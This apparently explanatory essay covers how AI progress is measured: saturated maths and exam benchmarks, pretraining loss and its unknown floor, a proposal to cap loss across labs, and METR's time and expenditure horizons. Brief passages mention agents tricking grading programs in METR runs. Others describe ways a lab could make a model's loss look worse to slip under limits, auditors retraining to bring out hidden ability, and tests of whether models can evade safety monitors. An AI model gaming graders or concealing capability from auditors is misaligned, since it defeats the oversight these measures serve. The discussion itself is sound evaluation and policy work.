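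OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the final score of 97.6% to 98% and says that the model saturates the test. The corrected Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so the model answered 40 correctly, while Claude Fable 5, at 90.2%, answered 37. A difference of three questions is too small to show which model is better, and the next model can beat 97.6% by only one question, however capable it is.

Astra also solved the only problem that no AI system had solved before. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. henry reports that Epoch then declared Tier 4 saturated.

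Epoch AI had already prepared a harder test. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per problem. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and four other leading models solved none.

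Astra scored 97.6% on one mathematics test and 3% on another in the same month. Epoch also made extra attempts with larger budgets, and Astra solved five of the problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Both scores may understate its mathematical ability, because translating a proof into Lean can be harder than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in the year, the proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

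Adamczewski and Bloom chose unsolved problems for *FrontierMath Erdős* because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has found, and because solving one shows directly that AI can extend human knowledge.

A test made of unsolved problems can have an unknown ceiling, however. In Epoch's separate collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, the solver must find objects that a computer can check, such as a graph with certain properties, and some of those objects may not exist. Adamczewski and Bloom relay an estimate that 10 to 40% of the problems are unsolvable. The highest possible score would then be between 60 and 90%. If a model's score levelled off at 75%, nobody could immediately tell whether the model had reached the limit of its ability or had solved every solvable problem.

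Models can have temporary ceilings too. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes an experiment from October 2025, in which a researcher ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times to see how many problems it could solve at least once. The estimate in the title was reasonable for the models of that autumn, but it did not apply to later models, which had solved nearly all of even the hardest tier within a year.

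### Humanity's Last Exam

Because leading models already scored above 90% on popular benchmarks such as MMLU, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a harder test with a much broader range of subjects. Experts from around the world wrote its 2,500 questions in mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. It was intended to be the last academic benchmark of its kind.

The best model scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam when the benchmark launched. *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, on systems-analysis.ru, lists the scores up to mid-2026, and Anthropic reported the latest score when it released Claude Fable 5.2.

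| Date | Leading score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 8% | Best at launch |
| March 2025 | 18.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Mid-2025 | About 25% | Grok 4 |
| Early 2026 | Mid-30s | Several |
| Mid-2026 | About 53% | Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | 74.2%, with tools | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The scores aren't all comparable, so part of the rise from 53% to 74.2% reflects different test conditions. Some scores cover only the questions without images, and the last comes from a model that could use tools, such as a search engine, which gives it an advantage over a model without them.

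Even so, the leading score has been passing through the steep part of an S-curve, and its growth should soon slow. If the simple formula held, halving the loss once more would raise the score from 74.2% to about 86%, and halving it again would raise it to about 93%. The gains would shrink from 12 points to 7 even though the model improved by the same proportion each time. Errors in the answer key can also put the practical ceiling below 100%, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found incorrect or physically impossible reference answers to 16 of 99 physics questions from this test.

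### Right once, or right every time

Most benchmarks measure how often a model is right on a single try. A company that wants to automate a job also needs to know whether the model will keep being right when it repeats the task with slight variations.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

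The researchers gave the questions to 18 models from leading developers, several times each, and scored the answers in three ways:

- **Single try:** how often one answer is right.
- **At least once:** how often the model succeeds in at least one of several tries.
- **Consistent:** how often it succeeds across repeated tries and close variants.

The five best models scored 96 to 98% on a single try and 100% on the "at least once" measure. They averaged 85.8% on consistency. Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time if its errors were independent.

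The differences between models are more revealing than the drop. The top five scored within 2 points of each other on a single try, but their consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* identifies GPT-6.2 Astra as the most consistent model (Faisal, 2026).

The contrast is far greater across a wider group of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including smaller and faster ones. All 12 scored at least 98.5% on the "at least once" measure, but their consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A business could build an automatic service on the most consistent of these models, but it would need somebody to check every answer from the least consistent.

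Part of this difference is visible in single-try scores. A model that scores 96% makes twice as many mistakes as one that scores 98%, although the scores look almost the same. Converting them to nines of reliability makes this easier to see. Converting the scores can't reveal the rest, because a single-try score doesn't show whether a model fails the same few questions every time or whether the questions it fails vary.

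These results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd to people. Many questions started from the kinds of mistakes that users had been sharing on social media. The questions therefore concentrate on known weaknesses, especially vision, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

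Consistency also has a ceiling of 100%, and the best model had already reached 92.4% when the benchmark came out. If models keep improving, the benchmark will soon be saturated too.

### A finished test and a finished job

Scores that level off near 100% on a benchmark are good evidence that models can do nearly all its tasks. The leveling off is no evidence that models have stopped improving, because scores would level off there even if models were improving as fast as ever.

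A saturated test can miss large differences in ability, as mathematics in autumn 2026 shows. Kelly and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as an example of recent AI progress. A model capable of such a proof could have beaten Astra by at most one question on Tier 4. Other measures still had room to show differences. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that an index built from many benchmarks put the top three models at 166, 164 and 162.

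But sometimes the benchmark task is the only one a user needs done. Suppose a museum wants to transcribe 20,000 handwritten labels once. A model that transcribes 99.9% correctly leaves about 20 mistakes, which a volunteer could correct in an afternoon. A model with 99.99% accuracy would leave about two. The more accurate model might be capable of far more difficult work, but it would save the museum only a few hours, so the museum should choose whichever model is cheaper.

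Akhtar and colleagues likewise argue that when a benchmark is a valid measure of a clearly defined skill, saturation means that models have mastered the skill, which is a success rather than a fault in the test. For the museum, the ceiling is real and further gains are worth little.

This conclusion holds only if the test resembles the job. The museum would need to test the model on a sample of its own labels, including the faded ones, and check whether it reads them equally well every time. If the museum later decided to transcribe ten million pages of letters, 99.9% accuracy per page would leave 10,000 pages with mistakes, and the better model would be worth paying for.

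## Pretraining loss as a measure with an unknown floor

Pretraining loss has an unknown floor, unlike benchmark scores, which have a known ceiling of 100%. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, nonetheless proposed loss as a common measure for AI developers. The paper includes the losses of OpenAI's own models over several years, which AI companies rarely publish.

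### The penalty for surprise

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate", which is 0.69 for a probability of 50%, 1.61 for 20%, 4.61 for 1%, and zero for 100%. The loss is the average penalty over all the tokens in a test text.

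Researchers also call this number *cross-entropy* or *log-perplexity*. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

### The part no model can remove

Even a perfect predictor would pay a penalty, because people don't always finish a sentence the same way. Suppose that after "I really like" people write only three words, and a model has learned their frequencies imperfectly:

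| Next word | How often people write it | Probability the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| chocolate | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| coffee | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| tea | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The best possible predictor gives each word its true frequency. With base-2 logarithms, which measure the penalty in bits, it pays 1 bit for "chocolate" and 2 bits for each of the others, for an average of 1.5. This average is the *entropy* of the text. The model in the table pays 2 bits for "chocolate", 2 for "coffee" and 1 for "tea", which averages 1.75. The extra 0.25 is the cost of its wrong probabilities. Statisticians call it the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

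loss = entropy + Kullback–Leibler divergence

The divergence is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. Better training can reduce only the divergence, so the entropy is the floor on the loss.

Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, which is equivalent to building a predictor. A program can store a text by giving short codes to the tokens that the model expects and long codes to the ones that surprise it. On average, it then needs about as many bits per token as the model's loss. In the example, the perfect predictor would need 1.5 bits per ending and the model 1.75:

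efficiency = entropy ÷ loss = 1.5 ÷ 1.75 = 86%

This is an efficiency ratio in the exact sense, because it divides the size of the shortest possible file by the size the model achieves. Its maximum is 1, and it doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm.

Unlike the sunlight that falls on a solar panel, the entropy of real text can't be measured directly. Almost every long passage occurs only once, so we can't count how often each possible next word follows it. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess a text letter by letter. With a hundred letters of context, his estimate was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

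The floor also depends on the kind of text and on how much of it the predictor is given. In a computer program, closing brackets add almost nothing to a good model's loss, while each digit of a random identification number adds 2.3 nats even for a perfect predictor. A function's name may be hard to predict from one file alone, but a model can often predict it easily if it is also given the file that defines the function.

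### Estimating the floor from a curve

Researchers usually estimate the floor by training many models and extending the curve. A *scaling law* describes how loss falls as developers increase a model's size, its data and its compute. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, ranks these laws among the most important empirical findings in deep learning, the field that includes language models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised this form in 2022:

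L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | The model's loss |
| N | The number of weights in the model |
| D | The number of tokens in its training data |
| A, B, α, β | Constants that researchers fit to their results |
| E | The loss that would remain with infinitely many weights and unlimited data |

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. If E really was the entropy, Chinchilla was 87% efficient. Making both the model and its data ten times larger would take about a hundred times as much compute and cut the avoidable loss roughly in half, from 0.247 to 0.124. This is close to the earlier estimate that halving it takes about 90 times as much compute.

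The estimate of E is less certain than it looks in the formula. On a chart with logarithmic scales, a loss falling towards zero would follow a straight line, and a floor above zero appears only as a slight bend. Researchers have to estimate the floor from that bend, using models they can afford to train, whose losses are still well above it. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed part of DeepMind's data from a chart, fitted the same formula again and got 1.82 for E instead of 1.69. The new fit gives Chinchilla nearly the same loss, but it cuts the avoidable part by more than a third, from 0.247 to about 0.157.

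E is also specific to one dataset and one *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens. It doesn't apply to OpenAI's code, for example, where GPT-3.5 already had a loss of about 0.99, far below DeepMind's supposed floor.

The fitted constant E is the loss that one kind of model approaches as developers scale it up. A better design might approach a lower value, just as stacked solar cells passed the limit for single-junction cells. The true entropy of the text would still be a lower limit for both designs, but a fit to the first can't show how far below E that entropy lies.

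### When 0.05 is a little and when it is a lot

A company's newest model might have a loss of 0.45, down from 0.50. Without knowing the floor, nobody can say whether the improvement is modest or enormous.

| Entropy floor | Avoidable loss, before and after | Share of avoidable loss removed | Efficiency, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 to 0.45 | 10% | Not meaningful |
| 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.15 | 25% | 60% to 67% |
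| 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.05 | 50% | 80% to 89% |
| 0.44 | 0.06 to 0.01 | 83% | 88% to 98% |

A fall of 0.05 in the loss always saves the same number of bits per token, but how much of the remaining error it removes and how much it leaves for later models to remove vary from row to row. Pretraining on this kind of text is nearly finished in the last row and has hardly begun in the first.

A flat curve is just as ambiguous. If a loss has stayed at 0.45 for two years, the models may be close to the floor, or developers may have stopped improving this stage of training and put their effort elsewhere.

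### OpenAI's thirteen models

Pachocki's published data cover 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from the company's own codebase. Weights & Biases, which makes software for training models, explains that OpenAI uses this text because public benchmarks tend to leak into training data, whereas OpenAI deliberately keeps this code out.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), from the news aggregator overfeed.news, lists the main milestones. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) adds figures for several models between them. The last column below converts each loss into the geometric average of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens.

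| Model or milestone | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 42% |
| A model that began to produce major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

A rise from 40% to 47% seems too small to separate a chatbot from a research mathematician, partly because loss is an average over every token, including brackets and commas. If one token in a thousand determines whether a proof works, and a model raises that token's probability from 1% to 50%, the average loss falls by only 0.004.

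It is therefore hard to predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki doesn't know what abilities to expect between 0.68 and 0.70 either, and warns that developers may not yet be testing for them.

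According to the same blog, the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Then, starting with GPT-5.3, it fell steeply. Someone who had seen only this chart at the end of 2025 could easily have concluded that OpenAI's models had plateaued.

### Seven times faster

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a turning point in February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and METR's range is four to ten, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

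Standard scaling laws suggest that the fall in pretraining loss should have slowed. Each 90-fold increase in compute halves the avoidable loss, so each one removes less than the last. If the avoidable loss is 0.40 and developers remove a fifth of what remains each year, the loss falls by 0.080 in the first year, 0.064 in the second and 0.051 in the third. To make it fall faster, they have to increase effective compute more quickly than before.

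How much more quickly depends on the floor. The table below applies the same 90-fold rule to a loss that falls from 0.90 to 0.744 over one year at METR's faster rate.

| Assumed floor | Avoidable loss, before and after | Growth in effective compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 to 0.744 | 3.4 times |
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.244 | 25 times |
| 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.144 | About 120 times |

These figures are rough because the 90-fold rule comes from other models and other text. In the early 2020s, developers increased the compute of their largest training runs by a factor of four or five each year. By that standard the first row would be ordinary and the last extraordinary, but the chart alone can't rule out either.

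The steep line can't continue for long in any case. A model at 0.76 that improved by 0.156 a year would reach zero in under five years, and a loss of zero would require predicting every random number in OpenAI's code. If the floor is at 0.60, the model would reach it in about one year.

The turning point may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In this account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied the improvements that had piled up, and then used the large amount of compute it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any more dramatic explanation should have to be more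 convincing than this one.

Anthropic's data give this account some support. In December 2026 the company published the loss curve of its Claude models. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though the speedup was less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. If OpenAI was partly catching up, its slope of 0.156 is a poor forecast for the years ahead.

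Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. That would help show whether the models after February 2026 predicted better because OpenAI used more compute to train them or because it trained them more efficiently.

### Is the bend real?

Toby Ord, whose half-life model was discussed earlier, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it used little held-out text. A small sample matters less here than in an opinion poll, because every model is tested on the same text, so a hard passage raises all their losses. It would be more of a problem if the passages happened to suit the newer models.

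The same blog relays a concern that the published losses may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split a text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict individually. If it split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss per token of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. This increase would be several times the recorded change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the flat part of the curve could hide some real progress. Correcting for the switch would make the later acceleration look smaller.

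Changes in training data can also distort comparisons over time. If a company doubles the share of code in its training mix, its next model will probably predict code better, even if it is no better at anything else. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the mix as an unglamorous choice that still produces gains.

This effect could be large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave the same results with a twelfth of the compute, while better methods gave them with a bit more than a quarter. Because the training data differed, Patel and Han ruled out comparing the models by their loss on one fixed text and used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. OpenAI's chart does compare models by their loss on one fixed text, although OpenAI's training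 data surely changed over the period it covers.

None of this shows that the bend is false. A fall from about 0.90 to 0.76 is large, and the models after the bend could do mathematics that the earlier ones could not. The doubts apply mainly to the exact slopes, and so to the figure of seven.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, chief science officer Jared Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

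Kaplan shows how much this leaves out by setting OpenAI's losses beside scores from a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Faisal reports the figures:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3, the pair compared earlier, are 22 points apart, and o1 falls between them. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a similar pattern, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

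GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, yet it scored below both o1 and o3. It is most fairly compared with GPT-4o, because neither was a reasoning model, and it scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Loss therefore still matters, but a model can gain a good deal of capability without a lower loss. Kaplan says that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

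Pachocki acknowledges that longer reasoning can't lower pretraining loss. The loss is calculated from the probability a model assigns to each next token in a fixed text, and the model can't write notes before predicting. Similarly, learning to use scrap paper wouldn't improve a mathematician's score on a test that required stating the next line of a proof instantly.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much open-weight models improve without a drop in loss. Among reasoning models with the same loss, the capability index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text. Somebody who tracked only the loss would therefore have missed about half of the progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the same share applies to the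 leading closed models.

In 2026 the two measures diverged in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss fell suddenly, but Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in two capability indices. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example when they reason at length, and that improving at this can raise benchmark results with little change in loss. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from longer reasoning until 2025 and more from better prediction afterwards, an index that reflects both could have risen steadily throughout. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits both periods.

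OpenAI's pretraining stalled on this measure from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the period in which the press first reported that scaling had hit a wall. OpenAI's models kept improving during that time, so the measure was clearly tracking the wrong stage of training.

### One yardstick for every laboratory

Pachocki wants a measure that developers can share, so that they can agree on limits and not pass them until they can monitor their models better. Loss has advantages for this because it is a single number from a simple procedure, and it has kept changing while many benchmarks became saturated. It also reflects better training methods, which a limit on compute would miss. Pachocki argues that new abilities come mainly from better compression, so a measure of compression should detect progress whether people or AI systems did the research.

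Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing models from one company. Davidmanheim (2026) writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This lowers Anthropic's loss per token. If two models both have a total penalty of 900 on a passage, but one company's tokenizer cuts it into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72, though the models predict equally well. This gap is larger than the one between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76.

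That particular problem is easy to fix by dividing the total penalty by the number of characters instead of tokens. When Davidmanheim raised the concern, several OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment would not be hard.

The companies would also have to use the same text. Each now uses its own, so Kaplan notes that the shapes of their curves can be compared but not the heights. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project think a trusted third party could quite easily prepare a shared dataset (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). This would put every model on one scale with one floor, but the floor would still be unknown, and the measure would favour companies whose training data happened to resemble the shared text.

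Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. Companies usually want their test results to look good, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to make their models look worse than they are. One crude trick would be to build a model that never produces the letter Z. The first Z in the test text would then have a probability of zero, making the loss infinite, even though the model could be extremely capable otherwise.

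A company could also use a subtler trick, taking 10% of the probability its model gives to each token and spreading it evenly over the whole vocabulary. The loss would rise from 0.76 to about 0.86, close to GPT-4.5's. But the order of the model's guesses would stay the same, so a user who always took the most likely token would notice no difference.

An auditor could spot either trick, and Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and briefly retrain a model to bring out hidden ability. They are less confident about cases where it is unclear what counts as cheating. A company might have good technical reasons to adopt an unusual tokenizer, or to train models to predict several tokens at once or fill in missing words. Its loss would then no longer measure the same thing as its competitors'. Davidmanheim thinks a pretrained model's loss is still harder to game than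 most alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages it.

Kaplan supports sharing loss data but would not rely on it alone. Faisal lists the measures Kaplan proposes in place of a single limit: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Larsen and colleagues also favour additional limits, though they would welcome a limit on loss even by itself.

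The unknown floor makes it hard to choose the limit. Pachocki lists this among the proposal's weaknesses because, as 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a small fall in loss close to the floor could bring a very large gain in intelligence. If the floor for OpenAI's code were zero, moving from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 9% of the avoidable loss. With a floor of 0.60 it would remove 44%, and with a floor of 0.65, 64%. Evenly spaced limits of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 could therefore allow a much bigger step each time.

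Researchers disagree about whether capability would stop growing once a model reached the floor. A perfect predictor of a text has nothing more to learn from it, so if new abilities come mainly from better compression, as Pachocki argues, they would lose their main source, at least for that kind of text. Raschka's view that later training depends on knowledge from pretraining also suggests that growth would be limited. But o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o without a lower loss, and Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. There is better evidence for continued growth in the near term, because models improved for more than two years while OpenAI's loss barely changed. But those years can't show how long such gains would last, and no model is known to have reached the floor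 on real text.

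## AI measures with no fixed maximum

Many measures of AI have no defined maximum, including the length of task a model can finish, its rating against other models, the amount of work many copies of it do in a day, and the number of new results it finds. All of them have practical limits. A model may finish the longest tasks in a test, an opponent may play perfectly, or a company may run out of chips.

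### Time horizon

A model with a 50% *time horizon* of two hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on the measure, proposed it because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can grade.
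2. It pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For some tasks METR has only an estimate.
3. Each agent attempts every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the grading program instead of doing the work.
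4. METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the agent's chance of success at every task length.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)ᵇ)

The exponent *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80% imply a *b* of about 1, so its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles.

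| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people in METR's tests start with little background, like new employees, so someone who already knows a project would often need less time. The even chance of success is an average across tasks. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

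METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A long task in METR's sense has parts that depend on one another, like debugging a program in which each repair exposes a new fault.

### From an hour to a working week

METR found in its first paper that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a factor of 3.3 a year. It grew faster with later models.

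| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | About a working week |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's inventors. The latest figure comes from METR's update of November 2026, which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which means it grows about tenfold a year.

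Growth has outpaced at least one well-informed forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls making a median forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached half that median.

The growth rate also depends on which tasks are in the test. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for the same models. Yearly growth therefore rose from a factor of about 10 to about 17.

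### Running out of long tasks

The time horizon has no mathematical maximum, but METR can only measure it with the tasks it has. According to METR (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The January revision had 31 longer tasks, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

Suppose a test has 30 tasks of 16 hours each, and an agent tries each one once. An agent with a true horizon of 16 hours should solve about 15. With bad luck it might solve 10, which implies a horizon of 8 hours under the halving rule, and with good luck it might solve 20, which implies 32 hours. An agent with a true horizon of 128 hours should solve about 27. If it solves 23, the estimate is 53 hours. If it solves all 30, the results set no upper limit on its horizon.

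For the strongest models, METR's test gives a believable minimum time horizon but not a believable maximum. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's estimated 12-hour time horizon, and explains that such intervals become very wide because the models have nearly saturated the test. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

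Small decisions in the analysis also matter more in this range. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be 5 or 28 hours. The trend is less sensitive to such errors because multiplying all horizons by the same factor doesn't change how often they double.

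Longer tests are expensive. At $150 an hour, a 40-hour attempt by one person costs $6,000, and one lasting a working year of 2,000 hours costs $300,000. At the recent pace, the horizon would grow tenfold during that year. METR's newest tasks therefore rely partly on estimates of how long people would take.

Hours are a good ratio scale for human time but an uneven scale for difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that multiplying human time by a given factor always makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks barely became harder for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

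The horizon also applies only to work that resembles the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

### Expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed the *expenditure horizon*, which, unlike the time horizon, takes into account how much an agent may spend. It is meant for problems where a solution can always be a little better. It is the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress, with the agent achieving more on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones.

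METR estimated the labor cost of improving the record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. The 78th record, set in March 2026, was 85.56 seconds. Interviews with two regular contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, which METR valued at roughly $2,500.

Here is how an agent with an expenditure horizon of $3,000 might compare, with invented figures for the agent:

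| Budget | Improvement by a person | Improvement by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $10,000 | 4.0% | 1.3% |

METR explains the agent's flattening curve by comparing optimisation to picking apples. If the agent can reach only the low branches, it soon strips them, and further spending gains almost nothing. For the same reason, running the agent twice doesn't double the gain.

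In the real test, METR spent more than $10,000 on agents and estimated horizons between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured the final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real but small improvements compared with everything people had already contributed. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of most agents' costs, so a set-up that spent less on them could do better.

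The expenditure horizon exists only while the two curves cross. If an agent could deliver every 1% for $2,000, however much it had already done, it would beat people at every budget and have no expenditure horizon. METR would then report the agent's price per 1% instead. Someone tracking only the expenditure horizon would see it grow and then disappear just when agents had become most useful. METR notes that if agents beat people at every budget throughout AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated.

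### Perfect play in chess

The Elo formula has no maximum rating, but there is a limit to how well anyone can play chess. Chess has a finite number of positions, and in each one at least one move leads to the best result the player can force. Nobody could outplay a player who always found such a move.

Most experts expect perfect play by both sides in chess to end in a draw. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that this is true of draughts, or checkers. Ratings count a draw as half a win, so if today's best chess program would already draw most of its games against a perfect player, its rating has little room to rise.

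| Perfect player's wins against the program (the rest are draws) | Perfect player's score | Elo points left to gain |
|---|---|---|
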